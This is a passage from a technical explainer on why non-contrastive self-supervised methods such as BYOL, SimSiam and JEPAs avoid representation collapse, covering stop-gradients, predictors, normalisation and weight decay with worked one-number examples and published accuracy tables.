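Layer normalisation rescales each photograph's activations without using the rest of the batch, so the failure of that version suggested that the other photographs were what mattered. Without normalisation, the outputs collapsed completely, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between different photographs. With batch normalisation, that average was 0.27, compared with 0.88 for two views of the same photograph.

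Imbue argued that subtracting the batch average makes the network learn how each photograph differs from the average one, so the other photographs in the batch act as hidden negatives. But it also found that the network could learn without batch normalisation if the researchers changed the optimiser or added weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Accuracy was much lower this way, and the network collapsed easily when the settings weren't right.

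A few months later, the BYOL team replied in *BYOL works even without batch statistics* (Richemond, Grill and colleagues, 2020). They confirmed that BYOL's accuracy on ImageNet falls to 0.1 percent when every batch normalisation layer is simply deleted. But they suspected a more ordinary cause, that deep networks train badly when their starting weights have the wrong scale, which batch normalisation corrects. Bad scaling should harm BYOL in two ways, because the network would both train badly and produce bad targets.

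To test this, they passed one batch through the network before training and recorded the average and standard deviation at each normalisation layer. They then removed the layers and built these numbers into the starting weights. Without the layers, one photograph could no longer influence the output for another. This network reached 65.7 percent accuracy after 1,000 epochs, so it hadn't collapsed.

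That was still well below BYOL's usual 74.3 percent, and hidden negatives might have explained the gap. Richemond and colleagues therefore combined group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels within a single photograph, with weight standardisation, which rescales the network's weights. Neither uses the rest of the batch, and BYOL reached 73.9 percent with them.

This refutes the claim that BYOL needs hidden comparisons between photographs. BYOL may still need normalisation, though, and the kind matters. Layer normalisation also uses no batch statistics, but when Richemond and colleagues put it in all three parts of the network, accuracy was 0.1 percent.

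In Chen and He's SimSiam experiments, a network collapsed even though it had batch normalisation throughout, including at the encoder's output. This is evidence against Imbue's earlier conclusion that batch normalisation makes collapse impossible. A normalisation layer usually ends with a trainable scale and offset, so the network can shrink the differences between photographs again after normalisation has restored them.

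### SimSiam as alternating optimisation

Chen and He proposed that the stop-gradient makes SimSiam solve a different problem from the one its loss suggests. Give every photograph x its own list of numbers η(x), which is free to take any value, and consider the loss

L(θ, η) = average of ‖f(view of x) − η(x)‖²

where θ stands for the encoder's weights and the average is over photographs and views. One way to reduce this loss is to alternate. First hold every η(x) fixed and train the encoder to match it. Then hold the encoder fixed and set each η(x) to its best value, which is the encoder's average output over all views of x. The clustering algorithm k-means works in the same way, alternating between moving the cluster centres and reassigning the points.

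SimSiam is then a rough version of this procedure that takes a single gradient step on the encoder before updating η and estimates the average over views from one view. The stop-gradient follows because η is constant while the encoder trains. In this account, the predictor makes up for using only one view by learning to predict the average.

Chen and He tested the account in two ways. If SimSiam alternates, it should also work with more encoder steps between updates of η. They therefore computed a set of targets and trained on it for 10 steps, 100 steps or a whole epoch before computing new ones. All three versions worked, and those with 10 and 100 steps did better than SimSiam. For the second test, they replaced the predictor with a stored moving average of each photograph's past outputs, with 80 percent weight on the old value. Accuracy was 55.0 percent with the moving average and no predictor,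 and 0.1 percent with neither.

The first test is good evidence that targets can be many steps old. The second is weaker evidence for the account of the predictor. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, reasoned that if the benefit comes from averaging over views, averaging many views at once should work even better. They used 10 and then 25 views per photograph, all computed with the latest weights, and the network collapsed both times. Their version of the stored average, which used only two views, didn't collapse. The stored average may therefore have helped because its outputs came from older weights.

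Even if the account is right, it doesn't explain why training avoids collapse. The new loss is also zero when the encoder's output and every η(x) equal the same constant. In the one-number example, the best η(x) is wx, and the encoder weight that best matches it is w/(1 + s). Each full round of alternation therefore multiplies the weight by 0.8, just as copying it into a fixed target did.

Chen and He acknowledge that their hypothesis does not explain why collapse is prevented. They offer only the intuition that the method may have trouble reaching a constant output, because a random network's outputs start out scattered and the method never adjusts all the η(x) together to reduce the loss.

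Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation. They split each output into the average over the batch, which all photographs share, and a remainder specific to each photograph. In collapse, the shared part dominates the output. In an experiment with one random negative per photograph, keeping only the negative's shared part raised accuracy from 36.2 to 47.4 percent, while keeping only its specific part made the network collapse. They argue that SimSiam's predictor and stop-gradient also counteract the shared part.

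Jha, Blaschko and colleagues (2024), in *The Common Stability Mechanism Behind Most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches*, extend this idea to BYOL and credit its moving average with limiting the growth of the shared part. Keeping the average output near zero rules out collapse to a nonzero constant, but the outputs can still collapse in other ways, as in the earlier yes-or-no example, where they also average zero.

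### Training that minimises no loss

These explanations all have to account for why training avoids collapse, when gradient descent normally lowers the loss and collapse gives the lowest loss. Grill and colleagues pointed out that BYOL doesn't update its target weights in the direction that would reduce the loss. They conjectured that BYOL's updates, taken together, aren't gradient descent on any other loss either.

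A stop-gradient has a similar effect. It doesn't change the value of the loss for any given weights, but it removes part of the gradient, so the update no longer follows the direction of steepest descent. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows the consequences in a small experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where one encoder for the images and another for the ten labels were trained to produce matching outputs. Without a stop-gradient, accuracy rose and then fell while the loss kept shrinking, and the closest pair of labels drifted together. With a stop-gradient, accuracy stayed high, the labels stayed apart, and the loss levelled off at a higher value. This was a single run of 200 epochs, and Yao and colleagues caution that rare collapses remain possible, especially in longer training.

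Ponce, Terver and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2025). They assume a squared-distance loss with weight decay, and smooth networks that end in a linear layer and give a nonzero output for at least one input and setting of the weights. Under these assumptions, the updates in stop-gradient and moving-average training are not the gradient of any smooth function, except possibly for special datasets. An arbitrarily small change to the data removes any such exception.

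The one-number example shows how the proof works. Add a predictor with a single weight p, so that the prediction is pw times the first view, and treat the target as a constant. Leaving out weight decay, the two gradients are

for w: (1 + s)p²w − pw

for p: (1 + s)pw² − w²

If both were partial derivatives of one smooth function, differentiating the first by p would give the same result as differentiating the second by w. The results are 2(1 + s)pw − w and 2(1 + s)pw − 2w, which differ by w, so no such function exists.

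Ponce and colleagues also prove that, in general, neither procedure minimises the original loss, and that if training converges, it does not end at the collapsed minimum. At a resting point, the gradient through the prediction is zero, but there is usually no reason for the rest of the full gradient, which flows through the target, to be zero there too. For the moving average, the proof assumes that the decay rate settles at a value other than 1, whereas BYOL raises it to 1. The result covers only total collapse, so it is compatible with the partial collapse of SimSiam's small encoders.

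They can say more when the encoder and predictor are both linear. Let A be the encoder's matrix of weights, B the predictor's, x and y the two views, and λ > 0 the strength of the weight decay. If gradients flow through both sides, gradient descent with very small steps gives

d/dt (½‖A‖²) = −(average of ‖BAx − Ay‖²) − λ‖A‖²

Neither term on the right can be positive, so A shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λt). The representation therefore collapses for any data and starting weights, even with a predictor. Yuandong Tian and colleagues proved this earlier under stronger assumptions.

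With a stop-gradient or a moving average, the equation no longer holds. If the weight decay is weak enough, nonzero resting points generally exist and are generally stable, so a network that starts near such a point will converge to it. But zero is also a resting point in the linear case, and the theory doesn't guarantee that training will avoid it. Ponce and colleagues simulated 10,000 random cases with a single input number, and every run converged. The moving average led to a nonzero solution in 92.8 percent of cases and the stop-gradient in 82.0 percent, and the rest collapsed to zero.

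Real networks may never converge. Ponce and colleagues trained a video model, V-JEPA, for 300,000 steps with each procedure, and the weights were still changing at the end, so the theorem about where training converges doesn't apply to these runs. Accuracy levelled off with the moving average, but with the stop-gradient it rose and then declined late in training, so a run that is doing well halfway through still needs checking.

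Recent practice is also mixed. In *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for engineering work, the most accurate JEPA had a moving-average target, but training often collapsed when the moving average was the only safeguard. A version with a spread term generally didn't collapse, even though it computed its targets with the same encoder it was training.

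## Choosing the predictor, and why a stop-gradient alone fails

Without a predictor, a stop-gradient only slows collapse down. In the one-number example, the loss is half the expected squared difference between w(x + n₁) and w(x + n₂). If training treats the second output as a constant, the gradient is the average of

w(n₁ − n₂)(x + n₁)

Since x, n₁ and n₂ are independent, only the n₁² term has a nonzero average, so the gradient is sw, compared with 2sw without the stop-gradient. The weight therefore falls as exp(−st) instead of exp(−2st). For s = 0.25, the weight reaches 0.082 at t = 10 instead of t = 5.

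The shrinking comes from noise in each view that the other doesn't share, which makes the best guess of the second view only 1/(1 + s), or 0.8, times the first. Without a predictor, the only way to scale down the guess is to lower w, but the next target is computed with the same w, so it shrinks too. A predictor with weight p can do the scaling instead. The gradient for w is then (1 + s)p²w − pw, as in the previous section, which is zero at p = 0.8.

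Chen and He derive the same halving for SimSiam. Without a predictor, the gradients of the two halves of its loss add up to exactly half the ordinary gradient, so the stop-gradient has the same effect as halving the loss. The derivation needs both halves, but a version with only one half also failed, as one would expect. SimSiam makes both views in the same way, so each contributes half of the gradient on average.

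A moving-average target doesn't prevent collapse either. In the one-number example, both weights still go to zero, as they did with repeated copying. Grill and colleagues point out that BYOL without its predictor is essentially Mean Teacher without the labels. Mean Teacher is an older method that also trains on some labelled examples, which keep it from collapsing.

### Removing, freezing and speeding up the predictor

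The table gives linear evaluation accuracy on ImageNet, after 100 epochs for SimSiam and 300 for BYOL.

| Method | Predictor | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | Two layers, learning rate falls during training | 67.7 |
| SimSiam | Two layers, constant learning rate | 68.1 |
| SimSiam | Random and frozen | 1.5 |
| SimSiam | None | 0.1 |
| BYOL | Two layers | 72.5 |
| BYOL | One linear layer | 71.5 |
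| BYOL | Three layers | 71.4 |
| BYOL | None | 0.2 |
| BYOL, no moving average | Two layers | 5.5 |
| BYOL, no moving average | Best linear predictor for each batch | 52.5 |
| BYOL, no moving average | Two layers, ten times the learning rate | 66.6 |

The run with the frozen predictor did not collapse, but it failed to converge. A frozen predictor can't adjust as the encoder changes. Chen and He suggest that a constant learning rate helps because it lets the predictor keep adapting to the latest representations.

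The shape of the predictor matters much less than whether it trains. With a single linear layer as its predictor, BYOL loses only one point of accuracy. When Chen and He added batch normalisation to the predictor's output, however, the loss oscillated and training became unstable, although the network didn't collapse. A predictor makes little difference in methods that use negative pairs. Adding one to SimCLR changed its accuracy from 69.4 to 69.1 percent.

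The predictor's learning speed relative to the layers before it seems to be what matters. Raising only the predictor's learning rate makes BYOL work without a moving average, but when Grill and colleagues also multiplied the projector's learning rate by ten, accuracy was only 8.3 percent. When they raised only the projector's learning rate, accuracy was 0.1 percent.

The one-number example behaves similarly. Suppose the predictor's learning rate is k times the encoder's. Dividing one update by the other shows that w² − p²/k stays constant during training. Training starts with s = 0.25, w = 0.3 and p = 1, so the predictor initially changes nothing. If k = 1, then w² = p² − 0.91, and w reaches zero when p has fallen only to 0.95. If k = 10, then w² = 0.1p² − 0.01, and p reaches 0.8 while w is still 0.23. At that point both gradients are zero, so w stops shrinking.

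The predictor also has to be on the side through which the encoder learns, and only on that side. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and SimSiam reached 66.6 percent accuracy. Putting a predictor on both sides led to collapse, because the predictor then becomes part of the encoder. The network also collapsed when they kept the predictor on one side but moved the stop-gradient to the predictor's input, so that the encoder learned only through the target.

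### The conditional-variance argument

Grill and colleagues offer a more general reason why a good predictor should prevent collapse. Let z be the online output and z′ the target. The argument has four steps:

1. The predictor that minimises the squared error outputs the average of z′ given z. The remaining loss is the conditional variance of z′ given z, summed over channels. This is the variation in the target that nobody could predict from z.
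2. Changing the encoder also changes which predictor is best. But the predictor is at its minimum, so a small change in it has no first-order effect on the loss. BYOL's update to the encoder is therefore the gradient of the conditional variance, even though it ignores this change.
3. Throwing away information about the input can't reduce the conditional variance. If z is constant, the conditional variance equals the full variance of the target, which is the largest value it can have.
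4. Adjusting the target to lower the conditional variance would make the target constant. BYOL instead moves the target weights towards the online weights, so information that the online network has picked up can enter the target.

With an optimal predictor, a constant online output is the worst solution for any target that varies. Grill and colleagues conjecture that this makes the collapsed state unstable.

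The argument assumes that the predictor is optimal throughout training and can represent any function. It also shows only that collapse is the worst solution, not that it is unstable. In the one-number example with a target weight of 1, the target has variance 1.25. Predicting it from z reduces this by 0.8, to 0.45, for any nonzero w, because the predictor can undo the encoder's scaling. An encoder with w = 0.001 therefore has the same loss as one with w = 1, and no gradient moves it away from zero.

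The argument also takes the target's variation as given. If the target has lost a feature, keeping that feature in z doesn't reduce the loss. The argument therefore doesn't rule out partial collapse, as in SimSiam's small encoders.

The best linear predictor for each batch reached only 52.5 percent accuracy, though it should have done very well if being close to optimal were all that mattered. A two-layer predictor trained at ten times the normal learning rate reached 66.6 percent. This comparison is weak evidence that a predictor can be trained too well, although it is sometimes read that way, because only one of the predictors was linear. Doubling the two-layer predictor's learning rate to twenty times the normal value hardly changed its accuracy (66.3 percent), so there was no clear penalty for learning faster.

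A more ordinary explanation is numerical instability. Finding the best linear predictor requires inverting a matrix built from the batch's outputs. *The Edge of Orthogonality* (Richemond, Tam and colleagues, 2023) suggests that early in training the outputs vary in too few directions for the inversion to be stable. The resulting predictor may fit one batch but work poorly on the next.

### Removing the average and the duplication

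Some predictors that are far from optimal also prevent collapse. Zhang and colleagues replaced SimSiam's predictor on CIFAR-100 with a single bias, a list of trainable numbers added to every output. This predictor can't learn any relationship between channels, yet accuracy was 49.8 percent. The trained bias pointed in almost the same direction as the average output, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. A single linear layer, with a function applied to its weights to keep them stable, reached 64.8 percent. Two linear layers in a row reached 66.7 percent, close to the usual predictor's 66.9 percent.

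They explain these results by splitting SimSiam's gradient. The loss pulls the prediction for view a towards the target from view b. This pull is the sum of two parts: a pull towards the prediction for view b, which would also exist in a symmetric network that collapses, and an extra part equal to the target minus that prediction. They then split the extra part into a shared average and a remainder, as they had done with the outputs, and trained with one or both:

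| What they kept of the extra part | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Average and remainder | 66.6 |
| Average only | 48.1 |
| Remainder only | 66.2 |
| Neither | 1 (collapse) |

The average partly cancels what all outputs share. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect of the remainder to decorrelation, which reduces duplication among channels. Either the average or the remainder is enough to avoid total collapse, but nearly all of the accuracy comes from the remainder.

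The experiment removes parts of the gradient one at a time, so it is good evidence about which parts matter. It explains less about why a trained predictor produces gradients with these properties, and it covers only one small encoder on one dataset.

### Keeping the variances up

Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, work out what the gradient does along each direction of the output. They study a linear predictor that they compute from the outputs instead of training it. Along each direction, the predictor multiplies the output by a number λ, which is larger when the output varies more in that direction. For the squared-distance loss in a linear network, the output along that direction changes at a relative rate proportional to

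λ(1 − λ)

The output grows when λ is below 1 and shrinks when λ is above 1. In every direction with some initial variation, λ approaches 1, so none of these directions collapses. This acts like a spread term, although the loss contains none. If gradients also flow through the target, the rate becomes −(1 − λ)², which is never positive, so the output shrinks.

With the cosine loss that BYOL and SimSiam use, directions with a small λ grow and those with a large λ shrink until all are equal, rather than approaching a fixed value.

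Because of the leading factor λ, directions with little variation also learn slowly. Halvagal and colleagues changed the loss to remove this factor. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with the changed loss reached 91.5 percent accuracy with or without a moving average. With the ordinary loss and the same kind of predictor, it reached 92.0 percent with a moving average, but the runs without one crashed. The moving average still helped the changed loss on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, where removing it lowered accuracy from 69.0 to 64.3 percent.

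The theory is less accurate about what happens without a predictor. For the squared distance, it predicts no learning, whereas the one-number weight shrinks at rate s. They differ because Halvagal and colleagues average over the views before calculating the change, which removes the noise. The noise in their simulation had a variance of only 0.01, at which the one-number weight would take about 69 units of time to halve. For the cosine loss, they predict very slow learning without collapse, but SimSiam without a predictor did collapse.

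Richemond and colleagues give a similar account using linear regression. With the best linear predictor for a batch, the predictions are the part of the targets that a linear map can produce from the online outputs, and the loss measures the rest. They argue that the predictor is close to an orthogonal projection, which keeps some directions unchanged and removes the others. In their ImageNet runs, the number of directions that a trained linear predictor kept generally grew over 100 epochs.

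This connects BYOL to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. PCA requires these directions to be perpendicular and of length 1, which prevents collapse. Richemond and colleagues propose that the predictor and the moving average together approximately enforce this requirement.

To test the idea, they replaced the trained predictor with matrices computed directly from the outputs' covariance. With a moving-average target, the best of these reached 68.8 percent on ImageNet after 100 epochs and 72.2 percent after 300, compared with 67.6 and 71.5 percent for a trained linear predictor. These figures depend on adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the computed matrix. Without it, the two best designs scored slightly below the trained predictor after 100 epochs.

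The projection is also only an approximation when views are noisy. In the earlier two-component example, the noise variances were 1 and 0.01. The best predictor therefore multiplies the components by 0.5 and 0.99, whereas a projection would multiply each by 0 or 1.

### Learning the weaker features

Both theories describe a symmetric predictor, in which channel i contributes to the prediction of channel j exactly as much as j contributes to the prediction of i. Wen and Li (2022), in *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, argue instead that asymmetry is the important property.

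One theoretical analysis covers a two-layer nonlinear network trained on data with a strong feature and a weak feature, where the strong one appears more often or with larger values. It proves that without a predictor the network undergoes dimensional collapse, in which every channel learns the strong feature, even if batch normalisation on the output prevents total collapse.

A trained predictor changes this in two stages. Suppose channel 1 learns the strong feature first. The predictor can then use channel 1 to predict the strong feature in channel 2's target, so learning it in channel 2 as well reduces the loss less. Wen and Li call this first stage the substitution effect. In the second stage, the acceleration effect, the strong feature supplied by the predictor increases the gradient for the weak feature in channel 2. This stage needs both the stop-gradient and output normalisation.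 If either is missing, all the channels learn the strong feature.

Wen and Li also initialized a linear predictor as the identity matrix and trained only its off-diagonal entries, which mix different channels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 was comparable to accuracy with the usual two-layer predictor. The off-diagonal entries grew early in training and then shrank, and the matrix did not become symmetric on the two CIFAR datasets. Results were much worse when the predictor was fixed as the identity throughout. A predictor that is close to the identity at the end of training may therefore have been essential earlier.

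Their account explains dimensional collapse better than the symmetric theories do, and it covers a predictor that is trained. But the proof is for two features and a small network, so it is uncertain how much of a ResNet-50's behaviour it explains.

The accounts also differ on how the predictor reaches its final form. Richemond and colleagues describe a predictor that starts with few directions and gains more until, in the ideal case, it becomes the identity. Wen and Li's predictor starts at the identity, moves away and often returns. The different starting points could explain the disagreement. Not every predictor ends up near the identity, though. In *Link Prediction with Non-Contrastive Learning* (2022), Shiao, Guo and colleagues used a version of BYOL to predict links in graphs, such as citations between papers. Their predictor usually stayed far from the identity, and the representations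 did not collapse.

### Starting values

More recent theory extends the analysis to agents that act in an environment. *TD-JEPA* (2025) describes a method that learns from recorded behaviour, without rewards, by predicting the representations of future states. The paper proves that the representations don't collapse in an idealised version with linear predictors, if training starts from suitable weights.

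That condition matters in the one-number example too. With s = 0.25, equal learning rates and p = 1 at the start, an encoder weight that starts at 1 settles at 0.8, while one that starts anywhere between 0 and 0.6 goes to zero. A predictor makes it possible to avoid collapse, but whether training avoids it can depend on the starting weights.

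## Calculating when a linear network escapes collapse

School calculus is enough to work out which starting weights make a linear network collapse. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) does this for BYOL and SimSiam, using a model that adds weight decay and an adjustable target to the one-number example.

As before, w is the encoder's weight, p is the predictor's and s is the variance of the noise in each view. Weight decay has strength h. The target network's weight is t times the online weight, so t = 1 describes SimSiam, and t below 1 describes a moving average that lags behind a growing encoder. (Here t is the target scale, not time.)

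The loss is half the average squared difference between the prediction pw(x + n₁) and the target tw(x + n₂). Because of the stop-gradient, only the prediction is differentiated. Two averages are needed: (x + n₁)² averages 1 + s, and (x + n₁)(x + n₂) averages 1. The gradients are then (1 + s)p²w − tpw for w and (1 + s)pw² − tw² for p. Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient, and weight decay subtracts h times the weight:

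w changes at rate pw(t − (1 + s)p) − hw

p changes at rate w²(t − (1 + s)p) − hp

The bracket is positive when p is below t/(1 + s), the value that gives the best predictions. Below that value, the loss makes both positive weights grow, while weight decay shrinks them.

To reduce the two equations to one, multiply the first by w and the second by p, and subtract. The terms with the bracket cancel, which leaves

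w² − p² changes at rate −2h(w² − p²)

With any weight decay, the difference between w² and p² therefore shrinks towards zero. Once w² = p², the weights stay on what we can call the balanced curve, where

p changes at rate p²(t − (1 + s)p) − hp

### A worked example

Take t = 1, s = 1 and h = 0.08. The rate becomes p²(1 − 2p) − 0.08p, which factors into

−2p(p − 0.1)(p − 0.4)

It is zero at p = 0, 0.1 and 0.4. These are the rest points, where training stops moving.

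| Predictor weight p | Rate of change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.00175 | towards 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | rest point |
| 0.2 | +0.008 | towards 0.4 |
| 0.3 | +0.012 | towards 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | rest point |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | towards 0.4 |

If p starts below 0.1, the network collapses, and if p starts above 0.1, it settles at 0.4. Training is slow near the boundary. From 0.2, p takes about 22 units of time to reach 0.39, but from 0.11 it takes about 54. From 0.09, p takes about 63 units to fall to 0.01, so a run that will collapse and one that won't can look alike for a long time.

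In general, the two nonzero rest points are

(t ± √(t² − 4h(1 + s))) / (2(1 + s))

If h is above t²/(4(1 + s)), the square root has no real value and zero is the only rest point. In the example, this happens when h is above 0.125, and the network then collapses from every starting point.

Now remove the stop-gradient and hold p at 0.4. The gradient through the prediction is −0.08w, which weight decay cancels exactly, so until now w had no reason to move. The gradient through the target adds (1 + s)w − pw, or 1.6w, so w falls as exp(−1.6 × time). For any p, the full rate of decay is

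s(p² + 1) + (p − 1)² + h

No term can be negative, so no predictor can prevent the collapse. The best choice, p = 0.5, only lowers the rate to 1.58.

### From one number to many

Real representations have many channels, so w and p become matrices. Tian and colleagues make several assumptions to keep the problem solvable:

- The networks are linear and have no constant offsets, and the loss is the squared distance, without rescaling to length 1.
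- Batches are large and training steps are very small.
- The target weights stay proportional to the online weights.
- The data vary equally in every direction, and the views add equal noise in every direction.
- The predictor is symmetric.

They then prove that, if a condition holds throughout training, the directions along which the predictor stretches its inputs gradually align with the directions along which those inputs vary. Once they align, the equations above apply to each direction separately, so some directions can collapse while others grow. When they trained a ResNet-18 on STL-10, the directions aligned, and a predictor with no symmetry constraint became more symmetric during training.

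If the predictor's learning rate is k times the encoder's, the condition for each direction is

(1 + s)(kw²/2 + p²) + 1.5h > tp

A larger k, a larger h or a smaller t makes the condition easier to satisfy. Without a moving average, t is 1, and the condition can fail early in training because tp is larger than the squared terms when the weights are small.

The experiments fit this explanation. The table gives accuracy on STL-10, in percent, for BYOL with a linear predictor.

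| Predictor and weight decay | Moving average | No moving average |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, decay on all weights | 74.5 | 72.9 |
| Symmetric, decay on all weights | 75.1 | 36.6 |
| Symmetric, decay on the predictor only | 71.9 | 71.1 |
| Symmetric, no decay | 71.8 | 43.0 |

The symmetric predictor failed without a moving average, but applying weight decay only to the predictor fixed this. It keeps p small relative to w, which helps satisfy the condition. Raising the predictor's learning rate also worked. But the theory doesn't explain why an unconstrained predictor does well without any of these remedies. On ImageNet, SimSiam with a linear predictor reached 68.1 percent when the predictor was unconstrained and 0.1 percent when it was symmetric, which supports Wen and Li's view that asymmetry matters.

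### Three settings and their costs

**Predictor speed.** Without weight decay, w² − p²/k stays constant, as in the earlier example, so a large k can keep w from reaching zero. But a large k also makes the encoder weight smaller on the balanced curve, where w equals p/√k. In the worked example, setting k = 10 lowers the encoder's resting weight from 0.4 to 0.13.

In the extreme case, the predictor is always optimal and the encoder hardly grows. When Tian and colleagues recomputed the best linear predictor for every batch, accuracy on STL-10 was 40.7 percent, compared with 74 to 75 percent for a trained predictor. Grill and colleagues got similarly disappointing results with BYOL, which Richemond and colleagues attributed to unstable matrix inversion. Tian and colleagues stabilised the calculation and averaged its inputs over batches, so instability is a less convincing explanation for their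 result.

**Weight decay.** Without weight decay, the final encoder weight depends on the starting weights. With it, w ends up tied to p, which is lower when the views are noisier, so the encoder also learns to give less weight to noisy directions. On STL-10, BYOL's accuracy fell from 74.5 to 70.6 percent without weight decay. But more decay also makes collapse more likely, as the worked example shows:

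| Weight decay h | Starts below this value collapse | Starts above it settle at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.044 | 0.456 |
| 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Above 0.125 | all | – |

When the target network is a moving average of the encoder, it lags behind while the encoder grows, so t is below 1. The predictor's best value, t/(1 + s), is therefore low at first and rises as the target catches up. This gives the directions time to line up, but it also slows training. A lower t also raises the collapse boundary. At h = 0.08, the boundary rises from 0.1 at t = 1 to 0.12 at t = 0.9. At t = 0.8 the two nonzero rest points merge at 0.2, and no starting point can escape collapse while t stays below 0.8. In practice t drifts back towards 1, so this risk is temporary.

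### DirectPred: computing the predictor

If the theory is right, the predictor doesn't need training. On the balanced curve p² is proportional to w², which is the variance of the encoder's output, so p should be proportional to the square root of that variance. DirectPred, Tian and colleagues' method, applies this rule directly:

1. Keep a running average of the matrix that holds the average product of each pair of the predictor's inputs.
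2. Find its eigenvectors, the perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary, and the eigenvalue v for each.
3. Build a linear predictor that multiplies each direction by √v plus a small constant, which helps weak directions grow.

They tested it in BYOL on ImageNet, keeping the moving-average target. The table gives linear evaluation accuracy in percent.

| Predictor | 60 epochs | 300 epochs |
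|---|---|---|
| Two layers, trained | 64.7 | 72.5 |
| DirectPred | 64.4 | 72.4 |
| One linear layer, trained | 59.4 | 69.9 |

DirectPred matched the two-layer predictor without any gradient descent on the predictor, which is good evidence that its rule captures what a predictor needs to do. Its lead over a trained linear layer is less certain, because Grill and colleagues had reached 71.5 percent with such a layer after 300 epochs.

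In *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) later found that DirectPred had no lead over a trained linear predictor. After 100 epochs, DirectPred reached 68.5 percent and the trained predictor 68.6. Their own method, DirectCopy, reached 68.8. DirectCopy avoids computing eigenvectors by using the matrix from step 1 as the predictor, after rescaling it and adding a small multiple of the identity. On STL-10, it reached 83.0 percent after 500 epochs, against 78.9 for DirectPred, but on CIFAR-100 it did slightly worse.

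The multiple of the identity matrix that is added has to be small. On STL-10, adding 0.2 times the identity raised DirectCopy's accuracy after 300 epochs from 81.2 to 82.0 percent, but adding the full identity lowered it to 31.1 percent. In the linear model, a small addition lets weaker directions escape collapse, while a large one makes zero the only rest point.

### Weight decay as a filter

Tian's group assumed equal noise in every direction, so their model can't show which features a network keeps. Wang and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model the views leave some directions unchanged and add noise to the rest, and the predictor is computed from the outputs, as in DirectPred or DirectCopy. With t = 1, the encoder's weight along a direction with noise s changes at rate

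w(p − (1 + s)p² − h)

The weight can only grow if p − (1 + s)p² is larger than h. That expression is largest at p = 1/(2(1 + s)), where it equals 1/(4(1 + s)). A direction therefore collapses from any start if

s > 1/(4h) − 1

At h = 0.08 the limit is 2.125, so the network discards any direction in which the views add more than 2.125 times as much variance as the data contain. It can keep the others if their weights start high enough.

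For the earlier input with two components, whose noise variances are 1 and 0.01, any h above 0.125 removes the first component, but removing the second takes an h above about 0.248. Between these values the network keeps only the cleaner component, which is a form of dimensional collapse. This is useful if the noisy component is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues prove that if a later task depends only on the kept directions, the number of labelled examples it needs grows with the number of those directions rather than the full size of the input. But the filter selects features only by how much the views change them, so if the views distort colour heavily, it will discard colour even when a later task needs it.

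Their experiments with DirectCopy show the expected rise and fall in accuracy (in percent, after 300 epochs):

| Weight decay | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5 | 85.4 |
| 0.0004 | 82.0 | 89.2 |
| 0.001 | 80.3 | 87.8 |
| 0.01 | 58.5 | 65.6 |

Stronger weight decay also left fewer large eigenvalues on CIFAR-10. This fits the theory, but weight decay affects deep networks in other ways that could contribute to the pattern in accuracy.

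### Drive and decay in JEPAs

A JEPA's two views are usually of different kinds, because the encoder receives an input with parts hidden while the target network may receive all of it. De Melo Costa and colleagues analyse a linear JEPA close to the collapsed state, where the encoder's weights are tiny. The predictor barely changes there, because its gradient depends on the square of the encoder's weights. They can therefore treat the predictor as fixed and work out whether the encoder's weights grow or shrink.

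In the one-number example without weight decay, w changes at rate

p × (target weight) − (1 + s)p² × w

The coefficient p is the drive, which moves the encoder towards the target. The coefficient (1 + s)p² is the decay, which shrinks the encoder. The encoder grows from a small start if the ratio of drive to decay is above 1, and shrinks if the ratio is below 1. This ratio is 1/((1 + s)p). For s = 1 it is 1/(2p), so the encoder grows if p is below 0.5.

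This also explains the earlier example with s = 0.25, where p started at 1, giving a ratio of 0.8, and encoder weights between 0 and 0.6 went to zero. Larger encoder weights escaped because they brought p down to 0.8, where the ratio is 1, before w had vanished. The starting ratio is therefore reliable only for small encoder weights.

Weight decay raises the requirement from 1 to 1 + h/decay. With h = 0.08 and s = 1:

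| Predictor weight p | Ratio | Ratio needed | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 17 | shrinks |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 2 | grows |
| 0.45 | 1.11 | 1.20 | shrinks |

The boundaries are the two rest points from before, p = 0.1 and p = 0.4. A small initial predictor therefore helps, but with weight decay it can be too small.

With many directions, the ratio is the product of a data factor and a predictor factor. In the example these are 1/(1 + s) and 1/p. For masked inputs, the data factor depends on how well the visible features predict the hidden ones. Suppose every feature has variance 1, the mask hides each with probability one half, the target uses the full input, and the predictor is the identity. A direction in which the data have variance v then has the ratio

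v/(0.5 + 0.5v)

This is 1.6 for v = 4 and 0.67 for v = 0.5. Each feature has variance 1 by itself, so v is above 1 only where several features vary together. The encoder therefore learns those shared patterns first.

The speed of the moving average changes only how fast the encoder grows or shrinks. With s = 1 and p = 0.25, the ratio is 2, and the encoder grows at a rate of about 0.10 if the target closes the gap to the online weights at rate 1, or about 0.009 if it closes the gap at rate 0.01. Tian's group found that a slow average could also enlarge the region that collapses, but they treated t as fixed when they calculated the boundary. De Melo Costa and colleagues follow the target weights separately, which is more realistic near collapse.

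### Testing the ratio

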